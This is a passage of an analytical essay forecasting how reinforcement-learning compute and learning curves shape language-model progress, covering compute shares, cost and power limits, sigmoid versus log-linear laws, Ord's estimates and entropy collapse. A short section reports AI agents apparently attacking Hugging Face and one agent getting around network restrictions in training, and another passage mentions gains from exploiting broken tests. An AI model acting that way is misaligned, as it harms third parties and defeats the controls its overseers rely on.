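Because RL compute was growing so quickly, a sixfold error in the starting ratio moves the projected date by only four months. With Erdil's figure for R1, RL compute in January 2025 was about 0.6% of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run, and growth at 1,000x a year would have closed the gap in 11 months. With 10²³ FLOP, the top of the range implied by DeepSeek's disclosed hours, the ratio was 0.1% and closing the gap would have taken 15 months.

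Growth in RL compute slows abruptly after parity, because RL already has half the training budget and taking the other half would only double it. If RL's share stays constant and the budget grows fourfold a year, the next tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four. Ord makes the same point in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, arguing that the scale-ups behind the first reasoning models' large gains were possible because RL compute started from a very low base, and that such scale-ups will soon be impractical. Extending the trend of 2024 and 2025 through 2027 would overestimate RL compute by orders of magnitude.

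### What share is worth paying for

Developers may prefer to stop below parity or go well beyond it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide compute between pretraining and RL. They used chess, where models are small enough to train many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them a fixed round of supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning, and then ran RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. For four model sizes, they started RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and recorded which combination of pretraining and RL gave the best result for each total compute budget.

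For the model with 20 million parameters, the RL share in the best combinations rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula to their runs:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the puzzle pass rate after RL, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C₀ a fixed reference level. The functions f and g are fitted. Searching over hypothetical budgets with this formula gave an optimal RL share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

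A very small RL share is usually a mistake because the pass rate rises with the logarithm of RL compute. Each doubling adds the same number of points while the pass rate is well below its ceiling. That gain takes another 1% of the budget if RL's share is 1%, but another 30% if its share is 30%. Pretraining also brings diminishing returns as the budget grows, which favours a larger share for RL.

The result depends on the measure, though. On pass@16, the fraction of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, RL brought smaller gains, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The search also covered budgets only up to 10²¹ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude below the largest language-model runs. The direction of the trend seems more informative than the 28% figure.

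It is uncertain even whether RL's share of compute will rise or fall. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, found that the optimal RL share first rises with the budget and then falls. They represented each training stage by a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. In their model, supervised fine-tuning gives feedback on every decision, though some of the labels are wrong. RL gives a reward only if all T decisions in an episode are right, which happens with probability P^T if each is right with probability P. With six decisions, a policy with 50% accuracy on each earns a reward in 1.6% of episodes, and one with 90% accuracy earns a reward in 53%. RL therefore starts very slowly unless supervised fine-tuning has already improved the policy's accuracy.

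That preparation also improves the accuracy that RL eventually reaches, so the optimal share of supervised examples in the fine-tuning budget rises as that budget grows. Noisier labels shift the optimum back towards RL. Pretraining gets the largest share of the total in every budget that Patel and colleagues show.

The two studies may disagree because they treat the supervised stage differently. Shen and colleagues kept it fixed, so extra compute could go only to pretraining or RL. Patel and colleagues let it grow and left out the cost of obtaining good examples, which they acknowledge is a real constraint. A developer that can't get many more good examples is probably closer to the chess study. Patel and colleagues' analytical model also uses single-layer networks and treats the decisions in an episode as independent, so its turning point can't be translated into a budget for a language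 model.

A cruder argument comes from the chip engineer Reiner Pope, who suggested in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that developers should split a model's lifetime compute about equally among pretraining, RL and serving users. He reasoned that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. Patel proposed giving half to serving users and a quarter to each training stage, which Pope accepted as equally valid. Both splits make RL half of training compute. But equalizing costs gives the exact minimum only in special cases. If the two costs follow power laws, for example, their exponents have to match. Pope also said that he lacked the laboratories' information about returns.

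Pope's RL share of one half and the chess study's 28% are closer than they look, because Pope was equalizing cost and Shen and colleagues counted FLOP. If pretraining runs at 25% of peak speed and RL at 10%, both within Denain and Wu's main ranges, then RL that uses 28% of the FLOP takes 49% of the GPU time. For a developer that pretrains its own models, a long-run RL share of a quarter to a half of training cost seems a reasonable central guess, though the evidence is thin. Developers also use RL to teach skills that ordinary text hardly covers, such as operating particular software, which could justify a larger share.

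### Money, chips and power

Even a developer that spent everything on RL could not have kept increasing its RL compute 1,000x a year for long. At a typical cloud price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours cost about $300,000. A thousand times that is $300 million, which a large laboratory can afford. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to $300 billion, more than 30 times the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI cites as OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research and development (R&D) compute.

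Chips impose a similar limit. Cursor, which is training its next model with SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, puts the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre at a million H100-equivalents. Ninety days on the whole site would provide about 2.2 billion GPU-hours, roughly 15,000 times what DeepSeek used for the RL training of R1-Zero and R1. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months from DeepSeek's level in January 2025, it would have reached that size by about June 2026. The fast phase has therefore ended or is very close to ending, regardless of what the laboratories have not disclosed.

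Developers have some reserves that could keep RL compute growing faster than the total budget for a while. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put it at 12% and 23%. Moving all of OpenAI's R&D compute into one final run would give a one-time tenfold increase. In practice, much of the compute outside final runs isn't available because it is needed for experiments that show how to run RL at a larger scale. Epoch AI thinks the need for such experiments is one reason OpenAI didn't scale GPT-5's post-training further.

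A laboratory can also increase its compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's compute could therefore grow faster than the world's supply for some years, but its share can rise by a factor of seven to ten at most.

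Developers need more time to add power than to add money. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres put Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would increase 16-fold in two years, which would take about 15 gigawatts without more efficient chips. Chips will become more efficient, and developers can spread work over several sites, but fourfold growth isn't guaranteed. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.55x a year, although Epoch AI expects a return to the faster trend.

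These numbers give a wide range for growth in RL compute over the year ahead. A developer already at parity would increase its RL compute about fourfold if total budgets follow the trend, but only about 1.5-fold if they grow as slowly as they did for leading models after GPT-4. A developer at a ratio of 5% could reach parity within the year and increase its RL compute about 40-fold, combining a roughly tenfold increase from the rising share with fourfold growth in the total budget.

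### Pauses in training

Forecasts based on chips and budgets assume that developers use the compute they have, but in the summer of 2026 some developers paused RL training for safety reasons. OpenAI found in July that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* and a report by Axios. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

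OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after one of its agents got around network restrictions during a training run. The pause would cover all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Short pauses barely change a compute forecast. If RL compute is growing fourfold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 5% lower on any given date, while a six-month delay halves it. The loss may be temporary, because developers keep installing chips during a pause and can run a larger job afterwards. If the pause covers only RL, they can also move idle chips to pretraining, which would lower RL's share of compute without reducing the total.

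The September pause is harder to model because its end depends on a judgement about safeguards. A simple forecast could project compute without interruptions and then add a delay with its own probabilities. For example, a forecaster might give each year a 50% chance of no pause, a 40% chance of a one-month pause and a 10% chance of a six-month pause. The expected delay is one month a year, but the six-month pause matters more than this average because it would by itself move a forecast from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2028.

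## From more compute and longer runs to a smaller gap

Quadrupling RL compute might raise a model's pass rate by 20 points or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how far training has already gone. Forecasters can estimate the effect from a learning curve, which plots the score on a fixed set of tasks against training compute. Researchers use two formulas for this curve. The sigmoid levels off at a ceiling, and the remaining gap to full marks stays open however much compute is added. Under the log-linear law, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so the gap keeps closing, though perhaps over decades. Most published runs are too short to show which formula is right.

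### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate with this sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- **R** is the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount C of RL compute.
- **R₀** is the pass rate before RL.
- **A** is the recipe's ceiling.
- **Cmid** is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- **B** is the steepness. A larger B packs more of the gain into a narrow range of compute around Cmid.

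The experiments behind this formula took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 maths problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 others. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into a recipe they call ScaleRL, and then removed one component at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They generally left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits, because the score rises almost linearly during the first pass through the training problems and follows the sigmoid only afterwards. ScaleRL's ceiling was 0.61 (±0.02), higher than those of the four established recipes they compared it with.

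Subtracting R from A gives the remaining gap to the ceiling:

A − R = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C/Cmid)^B)

Once C is well above Cmid, each doubling of compute divides this gap by about 2^B, which is 4 if B is 2. The table uses the ceiling of 0.61 and two invented values, a starting pass rate of 0.30 and a steepness of 2.

| Compute | Pass rate | Gap to ceiling | Gap to full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cmid | 0.455 | 0.155 | 0.545 |
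| 2 × Cmid | 0.548 | 0.062 | 0.452 |
| 5 × Cmid | 0.598 | 0.012 | 0.402 |
| 10 × Cmid | 0.607 | 0.003 | 0.393 |
| 100 × Cmid | 0.610 | 0.00003 | 0.390 |

Increasing compute from Cmid to ten times Cmid removes 98% of the gap to the ceiling but only 28% of the gap to full marks. Another tenfold increase would add a third of a point. A developer would surely stop before that, with a policy that still fails 39% of the problems.

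The steepness, B, strongly affects when saturation arrives, and it differs between subjects. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and code together, B was 2.05 for maths and 1.09 for code. According to the fitted curves, the model would make 99% of its total gain in maths after about 27,000 GPU-hours, and in code after about 113,000. A single saturation date for the whole run would therefore be misleading.

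### What moves the ceiling

Three changes to ScaleRL raised its ceiling by more than the margin of error:

| Run | Ceiling | Cmid, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

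The batch size is the number of attempts used for each weight update. The 100,000 GPU-hour run used the larger batch, so its ceiling was 0.645 rather than 0.61.

Higher numerical precision made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter model's final recipe but helped Scout. Under DAPO, a widely used RL algorithm, even the limit on how much one update can raise an output's probability changed the ceiling.

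Most other choices mainly affected speed. Removing any single component from the full recipe left the ceiling within the margin of error, but the model usually needed more compute to reach it. Some improvements in RL methods will therefore make performance saturate sooner without raising the ceiling. A forecaster who hears that a new algorithm is "twice as efficient" should ask whether it changes the ceiling (A) or only the speed (Cmid and B).

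Changes that raise the ceiling can give worse results early in a run. Longer attempts increased Cmid more than fourfold. If both runs started at 0.30, the standard recipe would lead by 0.59 to 0.45 after 10,000 GPU-hours, and the run with longer attempts would overtake it only at around 35,000, so a developer who compared the two in short runs would pick the recipe with the lower ceiling.

Better pretraining probably raises the ceiling too. Shen and colleagues estimated ceilings of 0.12 to 0.47 for ten runs of a chess model with 20 million parameters, and versions with a lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. They couldn't estimate ceilings for their larger models, which would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute per run before their curves flattened.

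### The log-linear law

For those larger models, Shen and colleagues used the log-linear law that also underlies their formula for dividing compute. For a single pretrained model, it is

R = R_ref + b × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase.

A forecast from this law is very sensitive to b. Suppose b is 5 percentage points. Going from 50% to 100% then takes ten tenfold increases in compute, or 10 billion times as much. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, each tenfold increase takes 1.66 years, and all ten take more than 16 years. With b at 15 points, going from 50% to 100% would take about five and a half years.

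The law can't hold indefinitely, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They derive it from the sigmoid, as the straight line that touches the curve at one point. The slope of that line is

b = 2.3 × B × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀)

The slope b is close to zero when the model has barely improved or is near its ceiling, and it is largest halfway between. With the invented numbers from the first table, b is 36 points per tenfold increase at Cmid but only 1.4 points at ten times Cmid. Someone who measured the slope at Cmid and extended the line would predict a pass rate of 0.81 at ten times the compute, but the sigmoid gives 0.607.

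A shallow slope can mean that training has barely begun to work or that it has nearly finished. Shen and colleagues found the second case on their easiest puzzles, where the largest models gained little from extra RL because they already solved most of the puzzles. They therefore measured slopes mainly on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, where models pretrained on more data gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, with a correlation of 0.84.

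Their full law, which predicts the slope and the reference score from a model's pretraining, was typically off by about 2 percentage points for a run left out of the fit. When they fitted the law only to smaller models and used it to predict every run of their largest model size, the typical error rose to 4.8 points. The larger error is probably more relevant to forecasting, since the next frontier model is often larger than the last. The evidence comes almost entirely from chess, although a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on maths showed the same pattern.

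### Why early data fit both curves

A sigmoid is almost straight in the middle of its climb. If a developer has scores from the invented curve in the first table only between half of Cmid and twice Cmid, a straight line through the two end points stays within about half a point of the sigmoid over that range. At four times Cmid, the line predicts 0.64 and the sigmoid predicts 0.59.

Still earlier data say almost nothing about the ceiling. When C is far below Cmid, the formula simplifies to approximately

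R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/Cmid)^B

At low compute, doubling the total gain A − R₀ has the same effect as reducing Cmid, so a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel out. With B = 2, one curve might have a ceiling of 0.61 and another a ceiling of 0.92 with its midpoint at 1.41 times the compute. Their pass rates differ by no more than about 0.1 points until compute reaches 30% of the first curve's Cmid. A test with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems can have a sampling error of up to 0.4 points, which is too large to distinguish the two curves. The ceiling can be measured only once the curve starts to bend.

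Even then, the estimate depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues refitted their longest run with a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is another fitted constant. The power law put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to the scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and at 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual run levelled off near 0.65. This is good evidence for the sigmoid on that task, but two reasonable formulas fitted to the same scores still gave ceilings about 0.35 apart.

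Khatri and colleagues tested their extrapolations by training for longer. They predicted the second half of the 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half, and they predicted Scout's score at 45,000 GPU-hours from a fit that ended at 16,000. Both predictions held up well, but they extrapolated compute by only about 2x and 2.8x. By the fitted curves, the 8-billion-parameter model had already made 93% of its total gain when the fitting period ended, and Scout had made about 90%. The tests therefore support using the sigmoid to predict the last part of a run, but they are much weaker evidence that it can predict the ceiling when a model has made only half of its gain.

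Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and got mixed results. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both laws fit the scores from the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run's scores fell increasingly below it.

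In the mixed run, the model scored 46.2% on the AIME 2024 problems at step 200, and the forecast from there depends heavily on which formula is used. The line rises by about 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, so it would reach 100% in about four years if compute grew fourfold a year. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 46.6%, which would mean that the model was already saturated. Each formula explained about 98% of the variation in the scores used to fit it, so the quality of the fit gave no reason to prefer one forecast over the other. The later scores favoured the sigmoid.

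The estimated ceiling also depends on the unit of compute. For the same run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Each step took more GPU-hours as the model's answers grew longer, so the curve has a different shape in each unit. A ten-point change from such a minor choice suggests that the ceiling was poorly determined.

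Cheng and colleagues also offer a reason why both laws work over short ranges. In their simplified model, a policy chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL gradually makes the strategies that earn reward more likely. Both laws approximate the resulting rise in score, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the range covered. The proof assumes a single training problem and a policy whose skill at carrying out strategies has stopped improving, so it explains why the laws give similar results better than it predicts when they will diverge.

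Another difference is that Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on problems from the same collection as the training problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks. Predictions were fairly reliable for maths and much less so for coding and planning. Some scores fell. After RL on maths alone, Qwen3-14B rose from 75.5% to 87.4% on a standard set of maths problems, but dropped from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of using software tools. A learning curve for the training tasks is therefore not a sound basis for forecasting slack on different ones.

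For a fixed recipe, it seems reasonable to trust a fitted curve for about one doubling of compute, and perhaps a little more if the curve has clearly bent. Projections often show RL compute growing at least fourfold in a year, so even a one-year forecast usually goes beyond what anyone has checked.

### Ord's estimate for frontier models

The largest developers publish very few learning curves, so the charts OpenAI released with its early reasoning models are unusually valuable. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used them to compare RL compute with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. He concluded that RL compute has to rise 10,000-fold to bring the same improvement as a 100-fold rise in inference compute.

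The argument starts with two panels in OpenAI's announcement of o1 that plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, each over a range of about 100x. The score rises from roughly 33% to 66% with more RL compute, and from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference compute. Ord judged the RL slope to be almost exactly half as steep as the inference slope. If going from 20% to 80% takes 100x as much inference compute, the same gain from RL would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000x as much compute.

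He took a second reading from OpenAI's chart for o3. The score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which covers the training of both o1 and o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Taken literally, the o1 readings imply that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute, and the o3 readings imply about 7,400 times. The 10,000x figure is rounded, and the charts don't support more precision.

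Ord also compared models at different token budgets. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which fits his rule because o3 had about ten times as much RL compute. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on two benchmarks. This second comparison is weak support because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, and the result fits Ord's rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much as o3.

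The returns may be poor partly because RL provides so little information per attempt. A model can write thousands of tokens and receive only a pass or a fail, while in pretraining it gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, with the same poor returns.

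Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. He combines the charts with two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute helps about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. This estimate is much more speculative, since an error in either conversion rate changes the answer by orders of magnitude.

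Ord's rate describes the middle of the climb, which is the most important qualification when applying it to slack. He notes that the straight lines are presumably the central part of an S-curve. If that curve runs from 0% to 100% and going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute, going from 80% to 99% would take roughly another 40,000-fold increase. If the ceiling is below 99%, no amount of compute would reach 99%.

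### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that more inference is often cheaper than more RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, and that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. Measuring slack at a fixed token budget may therefore miss much of what RL has added.

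Its main objection concerns the slope, which may depend on details that outsiders can't see. The o1 chart has only a few data points and no numbers on its compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In the ScaleRL experiments, the new recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to optimize RL for o1 and o3, when RL was still a small part of the cost. It also thinks better and more varied tasks have probably improved the returns since then.

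If the slope has doubled, the same improvement would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times, and at fourfold growth a year it would arrive in 3.3 years instead of 6.6. But the ScaleRL comparison doesn't establish that the slope has doubled. As Epoch AI points out, it used far less compute than o1 or o3. The GRPO run also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which may explain some of the difference in slope. Improvements since o3 seem likely, but we can only guess at their size.

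Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls five- to tenfold a year.

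This is evidence that slack at a fixed token budget can shrink quickly, though not that RL compute caused the reduction. At Ord's exchange rate, an 8.6-fold saving in tokens would correspond to about 74 times as much RL compute in eight months. OpenAI may have increased RL compute substantially over that period, but better pretraining, training data and algorithms could also have contributed. Models can also learn to reason more concisely. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

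Results from later frontier models have done little to establish the slope. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's April 2026 announcement of Muse Spark, in which the company reported that training scores rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. That suggests more RL was still helping at a large developer and that the curve had not visibly bent. But training scores can rise faster than scores on held-out tasks, and a sigmoid would also have a straight stretch before it bends.

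Ord's rule seems a reasonable pessimistic estimate for the effect of RL compute alone. It is a poor estimate of how quickly slack will shrink, because developers rarely add compute without also changing the model, the tasks and the algorithm. A forecaster who uses a steeper slope to account for those changes would count better methods twice by adding a separate allowance for them.

### Longer runs

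A developer can also use more compute by training the same model for longer. ProRL (2025), by Liu and colleagues, was an early demonstration. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and the model came to rival larger ones on some benchmarks. According to Khatri and colleagues, who use ProRL as a point of comparison, the model also found solution strategies beyond those of the original model. Keeping the run stable required several measures, including a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy and occasional resets.

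ScaleRL's longest run lasted 7,400 steps and used about six times as much compute as ProRL. It stayed stable and kept improving to the end, but slowly. According to the fitted curve, the second 50,000 GPU-hours brought only about 5% of the total gain. If the model started at 0.30, doubling the compute added only 1.6 points. Longer training therefore helps a lot when a run stopped early, but very little once its curve has flattened.

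Many runs never get that far. In the ScaleRL experiments, answers often grew until the length limit cut them off. With the smaller batch size, training usually became unstable once 10–15% of attempts were cut off, and performance did not recover without intervention. An early version of the recipe failed this way after about 3,500 GPU-hours. With the final recipe, fewer than 5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's attempts were cut off during most of training, and the share was even lower for Scout.

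When a developer reports that longer training stopped helping, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the recipe reached its ceiling or became unstable. The two call for opposite forecasts, because instability is often fixable and the score could start rising again with the next version. The share of attempts that hit the length limit would help to distinguish them, but developers of frontier models don't usually publish it.

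Long runs also reuse their tasks. One pass through the ScaleRL training problems took about 1,000 steps at the standard batch size, so more compute meant more passes. Each pass covered fewer problems as the model mastered the easy ones. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues found that scores on held-out problems from the same collection kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stopped improving, possibly because of this reuse. Larger batches avoided the problem. The gap on the training distribution can therefore keep closing after the model has stopped improving on other tasks.

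### The coding policy under each law

The two laws give very different forecasts for the hypothetical coding policy, which passes 630 of 1,000 tasks. Its ceiling is 650 tasks, and honest work can pass 700. Suppose the policy passed 400 before RL and its sigmoid has a steepness of 2. Then it has used 3.4 times Cmid and made 92% of its total gain. Suppose also that a straight line through its recent scores rises by 5 percentage points, or 50 tasks, per tenfold increase in compute.

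| RL compute | Passes under the sigmoid | Passes under the log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 630 | 630 |
| 4 times as much | 649 | 660 |
| 16 times as much | 650 | 690 |

If RL compute grows fourfold a year and none of the gains come from exploiting broken tests, the log-linear law gives 690 honest passes after two years. The sigmoid never reaches 690. If the developer has only 15 months, RL compute grows 5.7-fold and the log-linear law gives 668. Reaching 690 in that time would require a slope of about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

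A forecaster who accepts the sigmoid could still expect 690 passes, but only if the developer changes the recipe enough to raise the ceiling by more than 4 percentage points. In the ScaleRL experiments, longer attempts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, and a larger model raised it by 10.

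## Estimating what better exploration can add

The hypothetical coding policy levels off at 650 passes, although honest work could earn 700. One likely reason is that RL strengthens only the solutions that a policy samples, so a policy can stop improving on tasks that a slightly better one would soon master. More exploration, which means trying approaches that the policy doesn't usually take, can raise the level at which the policy plateaus, but the gain may come suddenly and is hard to predict from a learning curve.

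### Fifty steps that must all be right

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the policy gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A group of 16 rollouts then contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − 0.005)^16, or about 8%, and the policy learns nothing from the other 92% of groups.

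| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Groups of 16 with a success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 70,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 8% | 194 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 72% | 13 |
| 97% | 22% | 98% | 4.6 |
| 99% | 60% | nearly 100% | 1.7 |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 91% adds 0.4 points to the pass rate, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 24. Learning also speeds up as the pass rate rises, because more groups contain a success to learn from. In the analytical model of Patel and colleagues, RL starts with a plateau, followed by rapid improvement, and the plateau lasts longer when an episode has more steps. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the plateau in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on school maths problems. A developer may therefore be able to end a plateau with some worked examples when more RL compute would barely help.

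This makes smooth extrapolation risky. When success per step rises from 88% to 90%, the pass rate rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, and a forecaster who extended that curve would probably conclude that the task was out of reach for years. Raising success per step another nine points, to 99%, would bring the pass rate to 60%.

The average over a whole benchmark usually rises more smoothly than this. Tasks differ in length and difficulty, so their plateaus end at different times. Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes, so fewer mistakes lead to failure. And if one step is much harder than the other 49, the pass rate rises roughly in proportion to success on that step. A sudden rise in the average is most likely when many tasks depend on the same weak skill and the grader gives no partial credit.

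### Entropy collapse

Policies tend to explore less as training goes on. Researchers usually measure exploration by entropy, H. At each point in an answer, H is −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, and researchers average it over many points. If there are two possible tokens and they are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99%, H is 0.06. Exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is effectively choosing between, which is 2 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

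Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that in runs without any measure to preserve entropy, test performance R followed

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are fitted constants. As entropy falls, performance rises, until H reaches zero and there is nothing left to trade. Since exp(0) is 1, the formula puts the ceiling at b − a. With invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.7 for b, the score is 0.34 when H is 0.6, 0.48 when H is 0.1, and 0.50 at the end. A forecaster who sees an entropy of 0.1 would expect only two more points from that run.

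Most of the trade of entropy for performance happens early in training. According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and those steps produced 76% of the final gain. The paper covers eleven open models and three RL algorithms.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding an already likely token concentrates probability further and lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token spreads probability out and raises entropy. Cui and colleagues found that likely tokens mostly had the higher advantages, so the first effect dominated for nearly the whole run. *ENVS* (2026) points out that the losses of entropy compound, because each update uses attempts from a policy that earlier updates have narrowed.

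The formula may predict performance without entropy being the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers improved performance by minimizing entropy, and treats the causal question as open. The ceiling of b − a applies only to training runs that don't intervene on entropy, so it doesn't limit a developer who changes the training recipe.

### Remedies for entropy collapse

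The usual limit on how much one update can change a token's probability also holds back exploration. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so training is slow to promote a rare but good idea. Clip-higher raises the upper limit. Cui and colleagues proposed two other remedies, which act on the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. Clip-Cov restricts the updates on some of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes the policy for moving far from its previous probabilities on them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists settings for KL-Cov that apply the penalty to only 0.02% of tokens.

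Cui and colleagues' results appear in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of documentation for an open-source training library. They compared the remedies with GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, on seven maths benchmarks. The average gains in percentage points were:

| Remedy | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 1.8 | 4.5 |
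| KL-Cov | 2.0 | 6.4 |

After the baseline's entropy had flattened, entropy with KL-Cov stayed more than ten times higher. The larger model gained about 15 points on each of two AIME competitions but only 0.4 on MATH-500, where it already scored 84%. Each AIME has 30 problems, so 15 points is four or five problems.

Other tests suggest that higher entropy alone is not enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up but accuracy swung up and down, and a run with Clip-Cov in which answer length still eventually collapsed. In *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), Cheng, Xie and colleagues rewarded entropy directly and penalized drift from the original model. This combination gave the best results on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones, where scores were higher without it. This complicates forecasting because exploration has the most to add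 on hard problems.

### Does RL find new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether RL finds solutions that the original model lacked or only makes existing ones more frequent. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model's pass@k at a large k roughly limits what RL can add.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within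 256 attempts fell.

Such a reversal doesn't require any new solutions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 20% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 more than doubles to 45%, but pass@16 falls to 50%.

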